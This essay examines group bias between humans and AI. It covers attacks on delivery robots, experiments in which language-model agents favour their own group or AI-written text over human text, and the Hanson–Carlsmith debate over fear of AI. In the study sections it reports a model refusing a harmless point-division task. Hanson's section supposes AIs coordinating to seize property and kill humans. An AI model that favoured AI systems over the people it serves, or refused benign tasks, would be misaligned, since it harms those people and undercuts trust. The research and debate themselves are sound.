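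In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, attitudes toward AI did not predict how much people rewarded an AI for agreeing with them. Researchers could test generosity more directly by giving people the substratism scale and, some weeks later, having them divide their own money with an AI partner.

Age differences give a further reason to doubt that the people who express the most support for AI will also treat it best. In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, adults under 26 supported AI rights policies more than those aged 58 and over (2.68 compared with 1.81 out of 5). But in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, proposers under 30 penalised AI opponents more than older people did. These findings may not contradict each other, since the survey had only 22 people in its oldest group and the AI opponents in the game weren't supposed to be sentient.

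Most people who answer survey questions about sentient AI don't believe they have ever encountered it. In the 2024 national sample, 40% weren't sure that it was possible. Attitudes toward animals are very stable. When Caviola and colleagues gave 333 people the speciesism scale twice, four weeks apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. People have had all their lives to form opinions about animals, but their opinions about sentient AI might change quickly if it seemed to exist.

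Survey results also depend on who takes part. In 2024, the Prolific and national samples differed significantly on 82% of the AIMS questions, and age, politics or experience with AI did not reliably explain the gaps. Researchers therefore can't correct a Prolific sample just by adjusting its demographics. Experiments that recruit on Prolific may understate both how threatened Americans feel by AI and how much they care about it.

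In the national sample, 48% reported none of the experiences with AI that the survey listed, such as talking with an AI or reading a book about the moral status of AI. Only 4% had seen someone abuse a robot in person.

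## Attacks on robots and other AI systems in public

In late 2024, few Americans had seen anyone abuse a robot, but far fewer robots were on the streets then than now. Jacobs reports in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate* that one American company, Serve Robotics, went from about 100 delivery robots to roughly 2,000 in about a year. People who meet one on the pavement can ignore it, help it or kick it over without any prompting from an experimenter, so their behaviour is more natural than in a laboratory game. It is also harder to interpret, because usually nobody knows why they did it or whether they would have done the same to an ordinary object such as a bin.

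### hitchBOT and the children in the shopping mall

hitchBOT was a Canadian robot that travelled by getting lifts from strangers. It had already crossed Canada and parts of Europe when its makers sent it across the United States in 2015. The trip ended in Philadelphia, where someone wrecked it and took off its head. Frauke Zeller, one of its creators, called this "quite a setback" and said the team hadn't really expected it, as Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* recounts.

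Journalists still bring up hitchBOT when someone attacks a robot in Philadelphia. But IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* points out that hitchBOT had travelled thousands of miles with help from strangers, and that many people expressed support after it was destroyed. One vandal can end a trip like this even if everyone else who meets the robot leaves it intact.

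Around the same time, Dražen Brščić and his colleagues found that children in a Japanese shopping mall sometimes abused a social robot. The children insulted it, repeatedly blocked its way, and sometimes kicked and punched it. The researchers developed a way for the robot to escape.

To find out why children did this, researchers interviewed 23 who had seriously abused the robot. Most had been curious about how it would react or had enjoyed abusing it, and most thought of it as human-like. About half believed that it could perceive what they were doing. Seeing the robot as human-like therefore did not stop these children from abusing it. But the interviews did not include children who left the robot alone, so they cannot show whether seeing it this way makes abuse more or less likely.

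Children also mention peer pressure as a reason for abusing robots. Peer pressure is a group effect, but it differs from group bias because a child may kick a robot to impress his friends without having anything against robots.

### Delivery robots in 2026

Uber Eats began using delivery robots in Philadelphia in March 2026. *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) lists reports of people kicking, blocking, toppling, running over and climbing on them, and covering them in graffiti. One robot had been in the city for 18 days when someone kicked it over in front of a trolley full of people, according to *It's hitchBOT all over again* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (Chebanenko, 2026) reports that the two people responsible later set it back on its wheels. If they had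 hated the robot, they would probably have left it on its side.

Researchers who study robot abuse told Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, that people had been attacking robots across the country well before these robots arrived. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd pounding a robot in Los Angeles and a man trying to throw one off a bridge in Miami. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", got nearly 2.5 million views. People have also attacked robots in Britain. Wilkins reports in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* that someone sprayed "off our streets" on two robots in Sheffield, and that two men threw another into a bush in Leeds.

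Some people obstruct the robots without damaging them. On 14 October, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for disorderly conduct. She had stood in front of an Uber Eats robot and refused repeated orders to let it pass. *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Marvin was protesting against corporations that replace human delivery workers to increase their profits. She takes care not to block pedestrians, and plans to contest the charge on First Amendment grounds.

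Marvin estimates that she usually delays a robot by 10 to 15 minutes. After her arrest, she learned that Pennsylvania's vehicle code classifies delivery robots as pedestrians. According to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*, she told CNN that she had assumed she had more rights than the robot.

Other people help the robots. Serve's robots can ask passers-by to press the button at a pedestrian crossing, and some people post videos of themselves doing it. Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026) also describes William Gude, who films delivery robots' mistakes in Los Angeles and swears at them for an audience of nearly half a million. Viewers who feel protective of the robots have threatened to beat him up. Gude sometimes sets a fallen robot upright, to help pedestrians rather than out of pity.

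### How often people attack them

The most widely repeated rate of robot vandalism is about 2% of deliveries in Berkeley, California. It comes from Felipe Chávez, the chief executive of Kiwibot, which ran the robots. He said in The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?* that about 1,600 of the company's 80,000 deliveries there had involved reported vandalism. Wilkins dates the figure to 2020.

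Serve's figures come from its chief executive, Ali Kashani. He told Semafor (*Robot companies contend with human mischief*, 2026) that problems such as people kicking, riding on or defacing the robots arise on less than 1% of trips. He told Business Insider that the robots had not completed 11 of 10,000 recent deliveries. He then wrote in *Building Robots in Public* (2026) that the robots deliver 99.8% of the orders they pick up.

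| Company | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kiwibot | 2% | Deliveries with reported vandalism |
| Serve | Under 1% | Trips on which people interfered with the robot |
| Serve | 0.11% | Deliveries not completed, for any reason |
| Serve | 0.2% | Orders picked up but not delivered, for any reason |

The two lowest figures leave out attacks that don't stop a delivery, such as when someone sprays graffiti on a robot or kicks it over and sets it upright again, and they include robots that fell over by themselves. Comparing 2% with 0.11% therefore doesn't show that attacks became eighteen times rarer. Jacobs reports that Kashani has answered reports of hostility by citing the 99.8% completion rate, which doesn't measure hostility. Only the figure of under 1% counts roughly the same thing as Kiwibot's 2%, but it is an upper limit, so it could mean 900 incidents in 100,000 trips or only 90.

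Two other large operators have given no rate. Starship says that nobody has stolen a robot in more than nine million deliveries, and that interference is too rare for it to track as a major metric. Coco calls abuse and vandalism "immaterial to the business". All these companies want investors and city councils to believe that the public accepts their robots, so independent figures would be useful. Police records can't provide them because operators seldom report attacks, and a spokesperson for the Philadelphia police told The Business Times that they don't hear about an incident unless someone reports it.

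Even Kiwibot's rate is low compared with the number of people a robot meets. Kashani writes that a robot interacts with tens of pedestrians on each delivery. If it meets 50 people per delivery, a rate of 2% means about one encounter in 2,500 led to a report of vandalism.

Even a low attack rate can produce many attacks. There are about 5,000 delivery robots in the United States. If each made ten deliveries a day and people attacked the robot on one delivery in a thousand, there would be 50 attacks a day, more than enough to fill a social media feed.

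Filmed attacks are also a biased sample. People rarely post videos of pedestrians ignoring a robot. The videos also exaggerate how often people attack robots for attention, because people who want an audience make sure that someone is filming, while someone who kicks a robot for being in the way usually doesn't. Researchers have a category for attacks staged for the internet, according to Discover's *Humans and Our Alarming Fear of Robots*. Some people order food just to kick the robot that brings it. Videos of people helping robots are selected too, so they are no better as evidence of how most people behave.

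People seem to have treated electric scooters, which companies also leave on pavements, worse than they have treated robots. HERE, a mapping company, says people damaged or stole 200 of Scoot's new scooters in San Francisco within two weeks of their introduction. Zach Rash, who co-founded Coco, had watched people in Los Angeles kick scooters over and throw them into trees. He feared they would do the same to his robots, but they mostly didn't.

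A scooter makes no decisions, so bias against artificial agents can't explain why people threw scooters into trees. But comparing scooters with robots doesn't show that people like robots better, because scooters stand unattended all night and vandalizing a robot is riskier. Many robots carry cameras, Coco's have an alarm, and human supervisors can watch remotely.

It's unclear whether attacks will become rarer as the novelty wears off. A Kiwibot employee said in the Daily Bruin's *Human interference with Kiwi bots may result in reduced service quality* (2018) that people in Berkeley had become more accepting as they got used to the robots. Naomi Fitter, who studies delivery robots at Oregon State University, has found that attitudes toward them are generally positive, but warns that they could worsen if the robots keep getting in people's way.

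### Experiments on kicking a robot

In four experiments for her 2025 doctorate at Temple University, Lindsay Ouellette tested what makes people more or less willing to harm a food delivery robot. She distinguished between harming it as a means to an end, such as money or attention, and harming it because it seems to deserve it, for example for being slow or blocking the path (Temple Now, 2026). Rai and colleagues had drawn the same distinction for violence against humans.

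People were more willing to harm the robot for gain than to punish it. Ouellette told Billy Penn that she had expected the opposite because she thought a malfunctioning robot would provoke people. One in five college students surveyed said they would consider aggression against a robot for $100.

This is what Rai and colleagues' theory predicts for a victim that people think has little or no mind. But a simpler explanation is that $100 is a much better reason to kick something than a minor annoyance is. A robot that had run over someone's foot might have provoked more people. Saying you would consider kicking a robot is also different from kicking one. Ouellette's figure would mean more with a comparison, such as the share of students who would kick a bin for $100, which is probably far more than one in five.

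People were about as willing to harm a robot with human features as one without them, so companies that put eyes on their robots may not discourage vandals by doing so. Ouellette (2025) had reported in an earlier conference talk, *From Fiction to Friction*, that people were more aggressive toward a robot when its description was dehumanising. The two results could both be right if dehumanising descriptions make people care less about a robot but human features don't make them care more. Alternatively, the effect reported in the talk may have been due to chance.

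A robot's reactions may affect how people treat it more than its face does. Popular Science describes research suggesting that people feel bad for robots that make human-like sounds of pain, and may treat them less harshly. But the children in the Japanese mall abused the robot partly to see how it would react, so a reaction that deters an adult could encourage a child.

Ouellette also tested whether telling people that robots displace workers made them more willing to harm the robot, and found that it did not. This is weak evidence against the idea that people attack robots because of a realistic threat, since reading about lost jobs is very different from losing one. Someone whose job robots could take, such as a delivery courier, might have reacted differently.

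She concluded that dehumanisation helped people to see harming the robot as normal. It is hard to know what this means for a machine, because denying that a human victim is really human is a false claim that excuses cruelty, whereas a delivery robot really isn't human. Someone who says so may simply be explaining why they think a kick doesn't hurt it.

### Which of the motives are group bias

Most of the reasons people have given for attacking robots don't require attackers to think of robots as a group. These reasons include money, as in Ouellette's experiments, and fun. Josh Hooks, an engineering student, told the Daily Bruin that he had seen a cyclist in Berkeley ram a robot to see what would happen if it went flying. Donald Hantula, who supervised Ouellette's doctorate, thinks that vandals who now attack robots would otherwise damage bus stops and street signs.

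People who attack robots for an audience are harder to classify. They may have no feelings about robots, but their videos spread only if viewers enjoy them or are outraged by them. Ouellette thinks people respond to the videos because they are afraid of losing their jobs. If so, a video could be popular because of hostility toward AI even if the attacker was just showing off.

Many people are angry at robots for getting in their way. Robots have blocked ambulances and cluttered pavements. In Chicago, two crashed through the glass of bus shelters, and more than 3,000 residents signed a petition to ban the robots. Ouellette points out that people who walk slowly or stare at their phones cause similar frustration. Anger at a robot for blocking the way is a response to its behaviour, not its group. It would become group bias if someone held up by one robot took their anger out on another that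 had done nothing.

Others are angry at the companies. The Bold Italic quotes Michela Garber, a Berkeley graduate who found Kiwibot's robots cute but was partly glad when she thought they had gone. To her, they symbolised rising rents and the displacement of residents. Students also objected that Kiwibot paid the workers in Colombia who supervised its robots less than $2 an hour. People could make both complaints about a company with no robots. Kate Darling, who studies people's emotional connections to robots at MIT, thought tensions over the technology industry might be the main reason for the hostility in the Bay Area.

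A robot may also be the only part of the AI industry that an angry person can reach. People can't physically attack a chatbot, and they are unlikely to meet the head of an AI company. Eunisses Hernandez, a Los Angeles city councillor, told The Business Times that delivery robots are the closest many people get to AI outside the internet.

Fear for jobs is the motive most likely to involve group bias, because it can lead people to blame machines in general. Spider's Web's *Roboty z jedzeniem ofiarami agresji. Wandali nie obchodzi, że czekasz na kebsa* reports that someone in Washington state refused to press a crossing button for a robot, shouting that machines take people's jobs. That person refused one robot a small favour because of what machines in general were supposedly doing, and discrimination between human groups often works the same way. But helping the robot would also have helped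 the company that owned it, so even this case isn't clear evidence of group bias.

Marvin's protest is also about jobs, and she directs it at corporations. But she told CNN that machines in general encroach on people's lives, and according to Hindustan Times, she compared giving up the sidewalks to robots with having given up the streets to cars. So she does object to machines as a category, but that category includes ordinary cars, which people don't generally see as a rival social group. She wants space for pedestrians and work for couriers, and has given no sign of wanting to harm robots because they are robots.

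Slogans are similarly ambiguous. "Off our streets" could mean that the streets belong to humans, or to the people of Sheffield and not to a delivery company. "Protecting the world from AI" presents AI as an enemy, but it was the caption of a video made to attract viewers, and may have been a joke.

The word "clanker", which comes from *Star Wars* and which Billy Penn calls a slur for AI technology, is also ambiguous evidence of group bias. A slur insults everything in a category, so it looks more like group bias than kicking a robot does. But people can use a slur borrowed from science fiction without meaning much by it, and they lose nothing by doing so. Other insults are aimed at a single robot. In Los Angeles, a man who had been kicking a delivery robot crouched to look into its LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again. He treated it as something that could be insulted, but he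 may have been annoyed only with that robot.

Attacks on driverless cars are also hard to interpret. Popular Science mentions vandalism of cars run by Waymo and Cruise, including one that people burned. But crowds sometimes burn ordinary cars too, and an empty driverless car has no one to protect it.

Operators could test for bias against machines better than outside observers can, because many of their robots already record what happens around them. A company could randomly assign identical robots a sign saying that either a computer or a remote human driver was in control. Companies already employ remote supervisors, so they could make both signs true. If people attacked the robots with human drivers less often, they might be favouring humans, or they might be worried about upsetting the driver or getting caught. If people noticed the signs and attacked both kinds of robot equally often,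 bias against machines would be unlikely to explain much of the vandalism.

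## Tests of group bias in AI agents

Unlike a delivery robot, language models, the programs behind chatbots and many AI agents, might favor their own group. They learn from human writing, much of which praises the writer's own side and criticizes the other. Companies also use them to make decisions about people, for example in customer service and online moderation. If language models also sort others into groups, a conflict between people and machines could start with the machines.

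### "We are" and "They are"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 language models. Each model wrote about 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and a separate program classified every sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a higher share of positive sentences among those beginning "We are" as in-group favouritism, and a higher share of negative sentences among those beginning "They are" as out-group hostility.

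Of the 56 models that could continue from the two opening words alone, 52 showed favouritism and 50 showed hostility. The researchers ran the same analysis on human writing from the web and on real conversations between people and chatbots.

| Who wrote the sentences | Higher odds that "We are" is positive | Higher odds that "They are" is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Models continuing the two words | 93% | 115% |
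| People, on the web | 68% | 70% |
| Chatbots, in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users, in the same conversations | 86% | 158% |

These figures compare odds, which makes the difference look a little larger than it is. If 40% of "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean about 56% of "We are" sentences were positive.

Models that companies had trained further to follow instructions or give answers people like usually showed less bias. Most of these models needed a longer prompt that included a random sentence from the web, which may account for some of the difference.

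Hu and colleagues also showed that the bias depends on a model's training text. They gave several older models extra training on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of being positive were 86% higher for "We are" sentences than for "They are" sentences; afterwards, they were 361% higher. The odds of being negative were 83% higher for "They are" sentences before the training and 550% higher afterwards. When the researchers repeated the training on one small model without the tweets' positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them", its bias ended up about as low as before the extra training, or lower.

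It is less clear who "we" refers to in the models' sentences. One model wrote that "we" were a group of talented young people, and another apologised to a customer for the inconvenience, but neither was describing itself. Organisations write many of the sentences on the web that begin "We are", and they rarely describe themselves negatively. The study is good evidence that models reproduce a slant in human writing, but it doesn't show that they see themselves as members of any group.

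### Minimal groups of AI agents

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Tajfel's minimal group experiment on 64 agents, all using GPT-4o mini. Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 was an even split, and lower columns gave more to the first recipient and less to the second. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group.

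In one condition, the researchers randomly split the agents into two groups. In the second, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that everyone in the other group was human. The table shows the average column the agents chose when the recipients came from different groups.

| What the other group loses for each point the agent's own group gains | Other group is agents | Other group is human |
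|---|---|---|
| About two points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| One point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages were all between 6.47 and 7.05. So the agents favoured their own group over other agents, especially when the other group lost little as a result, but they treated humans evenly. In the one-for-one version, column 4 gave 15 points to the agent's own group and 9 to the other, while an even split would have given each group 12.

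Wang and colleagues think that models absorb group bias from human text and learn a norm of treating people fairly, which limits the bias. The norm seems fragile, because the bias could return when agents were unsure whether the other group was human. In practice, an AI agent often can't check whether it is dealing with a person.

But the agents may not have been thinking of themselves as AI. They were told that they were pupils at a boarding school, much like Tajfel's boys, and one explained that it wanted to support "my classmate". In the first condition, the agents may have been acting out how schoolchildren treat a rival group. Telling them that the other group was human may have made the school scenario less convincing as well as reminding them of a norm. The agents were also told that their own results would depend on what others gave them, so expecting favours in return could explain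 some of the bias, as Yamagishi argued for people. A better test of whether agents side with AI would leave out the school and have them choose between a recipient labelled AI and one labelled human.

Tajfel's experiments are probably also in models' training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran the minimal group procedure on gpt-oss-120B, which often refused to divide anything. When the groups were based on a taste for Klee or Kandinsky, it refused 14.4% of the time, or 23.8% if the prompt named Tajfel's study. When the groups were openly fictional and decided by a coin flip, naming the study reduced refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. When the prompt named the study and the model complied, it showed modest favouritism. Its behaviour evidently depended on whether it interpreted the task as real discrimination or a harmless exercise, so its choices in this procedure are a poor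 guide to what it would do elsewhere.

### Agents that can see each other's model family

Other agents have split into factions without being given a role to play. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five model families, a shared task. In one game the agents had to elect a leader, and in another they had to vote members out until a few were left. The group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained anything by supporting its own family. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two others of its choice.

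The agents that came to agree with each other shared a label in all 24 set-ups where agents could see family labels, and in none of the 12 where they couldn't. The factions still followed the labels when the researchers shuffled them so that every agent had the wrong family name, and when they replaced the names with colours, so the agents were not recognising members of their own family by their writing style.

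Labels also made the groups worse at their tasks. Groups with labels took 30% more rounds on average, generated 55% more text, and succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for groups without labels.

Loyalty is one explanation, but the agents had to agree on a candidate when there was almost nothing to distinguish one from another. They may have relied on the label because it was the easiest way to choose, which is also what critics say about participants in Tajfel's procedure. If each faction starts by backing one of its own, the agents can fail to agree even if none of them cares which faction wins. Researchers could test this by giving the agents useful information about the candidates and seeing whether the factions disappear.

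### Similar sources and correct answers

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the right answer, which is a better guide than a group label. Each agent played a character, such as a 35-year-old software engineer, and answered a multiple-choice question. It then saw answers from two other agents, one playing a similar character and one playing a different one, and answered again. The table covers the cases where the two characters differed most in their similarity to the agent's own. It shows how often the agent's final answer was correct on a set of difficult exam questions.

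| Model | Both others wrong | Only the dissimilar one right | Only the similar one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from a dissimilar character barely helped GPT-4o and didn't help DeepSeek-V3. The bias nearly disappeared when the researchers hid the characters' descriptions, and it shrank considerably when they told agents to judge answers only on the facts.

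The gap was much smaller when an agent heard from only one other agent. GPT-4o then adopted a wrong answer 38.3% of the time from a similar character and 30.8% from a dissimilar one. So agents followed even dissimilar characters fairly often, and similarity mattered most when they had to choose whom to follow. People playing games with AI partners also seem to discriminate more when they face a human and an AI at once.

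Some of this bias may reflect judgements about expertise. In one of the researchers' examples, a software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist, and trusting the data scientist on a technical question would be sensible. Using many different characters should reduce this problem but may not remove it. GPT-4o was also more biased in subjects where it knew less (r = −0.70 between its accuracy and its bias), as one would expect if it used similarity as a clue when unsure. The researchers told agents to answer without showing any reasoning, so the agents had little chance to work out who was right.

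All the characters in this study were human. An agent that trusts other engineers while playing an engineer may just be playing the role convincingly, and we can't tell from its choices whether it would trust an AI over a person.

### Text written by people and text written by AI

The closest thing to evidence of bias against humans comes from Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*. They took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and paired a description of each by a human with one by a language model. Five models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair in both orders. Human research assistants also chose between some of the pairs without knowing who had written what. These are the results when GPT-4 had written the AI description:

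| Item | Models chose the AI description | People chose the AI description |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

There were only 13 human judges, and the gap between people and models did not always appear. When GPT-3.5 had written the film summaries, people chose them 57% of the time and models chose them 56% of the time.

Nobody told the models who had written each description, so they could respond only to the text, whereas employers in a correspondence study also see a name. Yu (2025) argues in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the models may simply prefer a certain style, or that the AI descriptions may be better written. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Yu et al* that better writing should have appealed to the human judges just as much. They accept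 that the models may be reacting to style, but point out that this would hurt people in the same way. Someone who writes her own advertisement could lose sales to a competitor who used a chatbot, even if the model choosing between the advertisements has no concept of humans as a group.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and found almost no sign that models favour their own writing, as they would if they were loyal to their own kind in a narrow sense. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how much all the models liked it and how much each model liked AI text in general. That difference could be due to chance, and the true figure is unlikely to be much above 4 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question matters to its business,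 but the data are public.

This result can't rule out loyalty to AI in general, because such loyalty would lead all the models to prefer AI text. Swapping the labels would be a better test. If models still preferred AI-written text when the prompt said a human had written it, style would be the likely reason. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chae and colleagues in which telling a model that it had written a text changed the score it gave, so labels can have some effect too.

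### A copied pattern or a motive

A person with a group bias usually cares, at least a little, how their group does. A language model could make the same choices just by continuing a story the way people usually write it. We can't tell whether a model cares about its group from the fact that its bias comes from human text, since people also learn from others whom to favour. Changing the situation is a more useful test. A real wish to help one's own group should persist when it means giving something up, and it shouldn't reverse because the other members behave differently.

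*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested group bias in 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models from Anthropic. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups repeatedly divided ten points between a member of each group. In one version, as in Tajfel's experiments, the agents couldn't keep any points. Among the 12 OpenAI models with a sizeable bias in that version, agents typically gave the in-group member about 6 points more than the out-group member because of the label alone. When agents could keep points, the gap fell to about 2.

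That fall is partly because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide unequally. A gap of two points is still a bias. People also favour their own group when giving leaves them with less, so this test alone doesn't distinguish models from people.

In Chen's second, more telling test, agents that had seen ten rounds in which each group favoured its own became much more biased, even toward strangers who shared a label with one of the groups. Chen then gave agents false histories. When they read that the groups had shared equally, their bias nearly disappeared. When they read that their own group had favoured the other one, all 15 OpenAI models favoured the other group too. A fixed wish for one's own group to come out ahead can't easily explain this, and Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. Human participants in Grigoryan and colleagues'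 experiments also behaved as they expected their group to behave. But conformity is different from loyalty to a group, and it may not be a motive at all.

Chen also found that agents rarely left their group for a richer one, even when moving was free. This looks more like loyalty, but an agent with no particular reason to act would also stay, and many of the weaker models did move when the richer group invited them.

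The newest models in the study showed almost no bias by default. GPT-6 Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also divided them almost evenly. But GPT-6 Astra responded strongly to a false history in which each group favoured its own. Newer models may still copy favouritism they see in others, so a fair result from an agent tested alone is weak evidence of how it would behave among biased agents.

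A harder test would resemble ordinary work. Researchers could have an agent divide computing time between requests from people and from other AI systems, without mentioning groups, and score the agent on how much useful work gets done. If the agent kept favouring AI systems however the task was worded, even when this lowered its score, the bias could reasonably be called a motive. If the bias changed with the wording, or matched whatever record the agent had just read, imitation would be the better explanation. Laurito and colleagues also suggest looking inside the models for the concepts that drive their choices. That could show whether a model choosing between two advertisements detects that an AI wrote one of them, or only that it is well written.

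## The dispute over whether distrust of AI is prejudice

The tests of AI agents don't show that any of them side with machines against people. Many people fear AI anyway. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher in the 1980s and early 1990s, thinks much of this fear is ordinary group bias. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson has noticed a real problem, but he also thinks fear of AI can be justified.

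### Hanson's argument

In the Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson describes "othering" as singling out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. He thinks people do this when they expect a conflict and believe they will do better by refusing to trade or negotiate with the other side. He attributes the othering of AI partly to prejudice, because some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and partly to fear of change.

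Hanson then discussed AI risk with more than a dozen people with a wide range of views. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), he concludes that the best single explanation for their disagreements is how strongly each person sides with humans against AI. He noticed that people who worry more about AI tend to think that human values change slowly and that goodwill keeps the peace between humans. They also tend to put less moral value on AI experiences and to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at coordinating with each other. Hanson thinks this pattern would be puzzling unless partiality were driving it.

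But a single factual belief could also connect many of them. Whatever their group loyalties, people who think training gives an AI only a shallow copy of human values will expect AIs to be deceptive and dangerous. Hanson accepts that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it. He also didn't measure any of this, and the survey by Pauketat and Anthis doesn't fit his account well, because people who felt more threatened by AI were not detectably more likely to exclude it from moral consideration.

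Hanson also argues, in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), also in Quillette, that people are misapplying an instinct that evolved to make them wary of strange and powerful rivals, because future AIs are our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of later generations, and thinks that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He therefore thinks people will be passing on human genes if they build AIs that value friendship, laughter and law, and those AIs build others that do too.

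He compares fear of AI to a proposal to stop anyone from leaving Earth, in case people in space eventually outnumber those on Earth and attack them. Taking sides might make sense if both populations already existed, but nobody lives in space yet, and the people who eventually do will be descendants of people on Earth.

Descent alone is a weak reason for trust. People sometimes have good reason to fear their own children, and what natural selection favours doesn't determine what anyone should want. AIs might also inherit the wrong parts of human culture, since a model trained on human writing can learn to swindle people as well as comfort them.

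Hanson has a better argument, which doesn't require AIs to be harmless. Human values have changed greatly over history, and he expects them to keep changing even without AI. Future humans will take over from us, and they may value things we would hate. They might even rebel and seize property. Yet few people want to control their great-grandchildren's values as tightly as those of AIs. If the risks are similar, treating the two so differently looks like favouritism.

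He does consider some fears reasonable. A sudden shift to an economy run by AIs could leave most people without wages, and he recommends insurance against this. He also accepts that a coalition of AIs and their allies could seize property and kill most humans. But he says that groups of humans could do the same, and that law and competition, which mainly stop them, could restrain AIs too.

### Carlsmith's reply

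Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, breaks Hanson's argument into three steps:

1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments or steal property, and more likely to create a future with almost no value.
2. AIs are not in fact more likely to do these things.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism toward one's own group.

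Carlsmith mainly disagrees with the second step. He imagines a man called Bob, who differs from you in that he likes to murder people. If Bob gains a lot of power, you are right to fear him and may be right to try to control him. Carlsmith grants that people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, and that this is a good reason to be wary of such fears. But he says tolerance has never required people to accept every difference.

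Hanson expects AIs to resemble humans because companies will design them for roles that humans now fill. Carlsmith thinks this inference is hasty, since an AI could do an accountant's job without sharing an accountant's values. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting people if AIs held most of the hard power.

How much danger AIs pose to people may depend on whether they act together. One reader commented that Carlsmith's essay overlooks this part of Hanson's argument. Intelligent people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't, because they have no common cause. Assuming that all AIs would unite could be an example of how people often see members of an out-group as more alike than they are. Another reader replied that unless many AIs are reliably on people's side, humans could end up just as badly off even if AIs don't unite.

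Carlsmith takes the comparison with future humans more seriously. Suppose human values would drift until they horrified us, even after we had fully understood and thought about them. Carlsmith points out that this would be a reason to worry about future humans too, and to exert more control over the future, rather than to relax about AI.

Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone would be glad of whatever process gave them their values, even beings who wanted to maximise suffering. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad they didn't. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily take comfort from this, because he thinks reason had little to do with how values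 changed.

Even so, Carlsmith is uneasy about controlling what future minds will value. In his next essay, he calls parts of Hanson's critique implausible but says it points to "a real discomfort".

Carlsmith also denies that people who fear AI must be prejudiced against silicon, an attitude called substratism. He says that several prominent worriers are generally happy to care about AI that can feel, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Fearing AI is compatible with caring about it, just as a society can lock someone up and still feed them, refuse to torture them and review their case. But Carlsmith fears that humanity will get the treatment of digital minds "horribly wrong", and thinks that people who worry about AI risk pay too little attention to the conflict between safety and welfare. Safety measures such as constant surveillance and retraining could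 seriously wrong an AI if it can feel.

### How to tell caution from prejudice

Caution about an AI system is better grounded when it is based on what the system has done and would lessen if the system behaved well. Similarly, fearing someone because he has tried to kill a person is better grounded than fearing him because he is foreign.

Suppose a company requires a new AI agent to get approval for every payment. If the company applies the same rule to new employees, and drops it for either after a year without mistakes, it is being cautious. If it keeps the rule only for the agent, however well the agent does, group bias becomes a more likely explanation, though the company might have another reason, such as being unable to sue the agent.

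This test is harder to apply to the systems Yudkowsky fears most, because nobody has built them yet and they have no record. But regulators ask for trials of a new drug before it has hurt anyone, and this isn't prejudice, because a good result will satisfy them. Hanson would rather deal with problems once people understand them better. That makes sense if early failures are small enough to learn from, but much less sense if the first serious failure could be irreversible. Two unbiased people could disagree about which is true.

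### Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026

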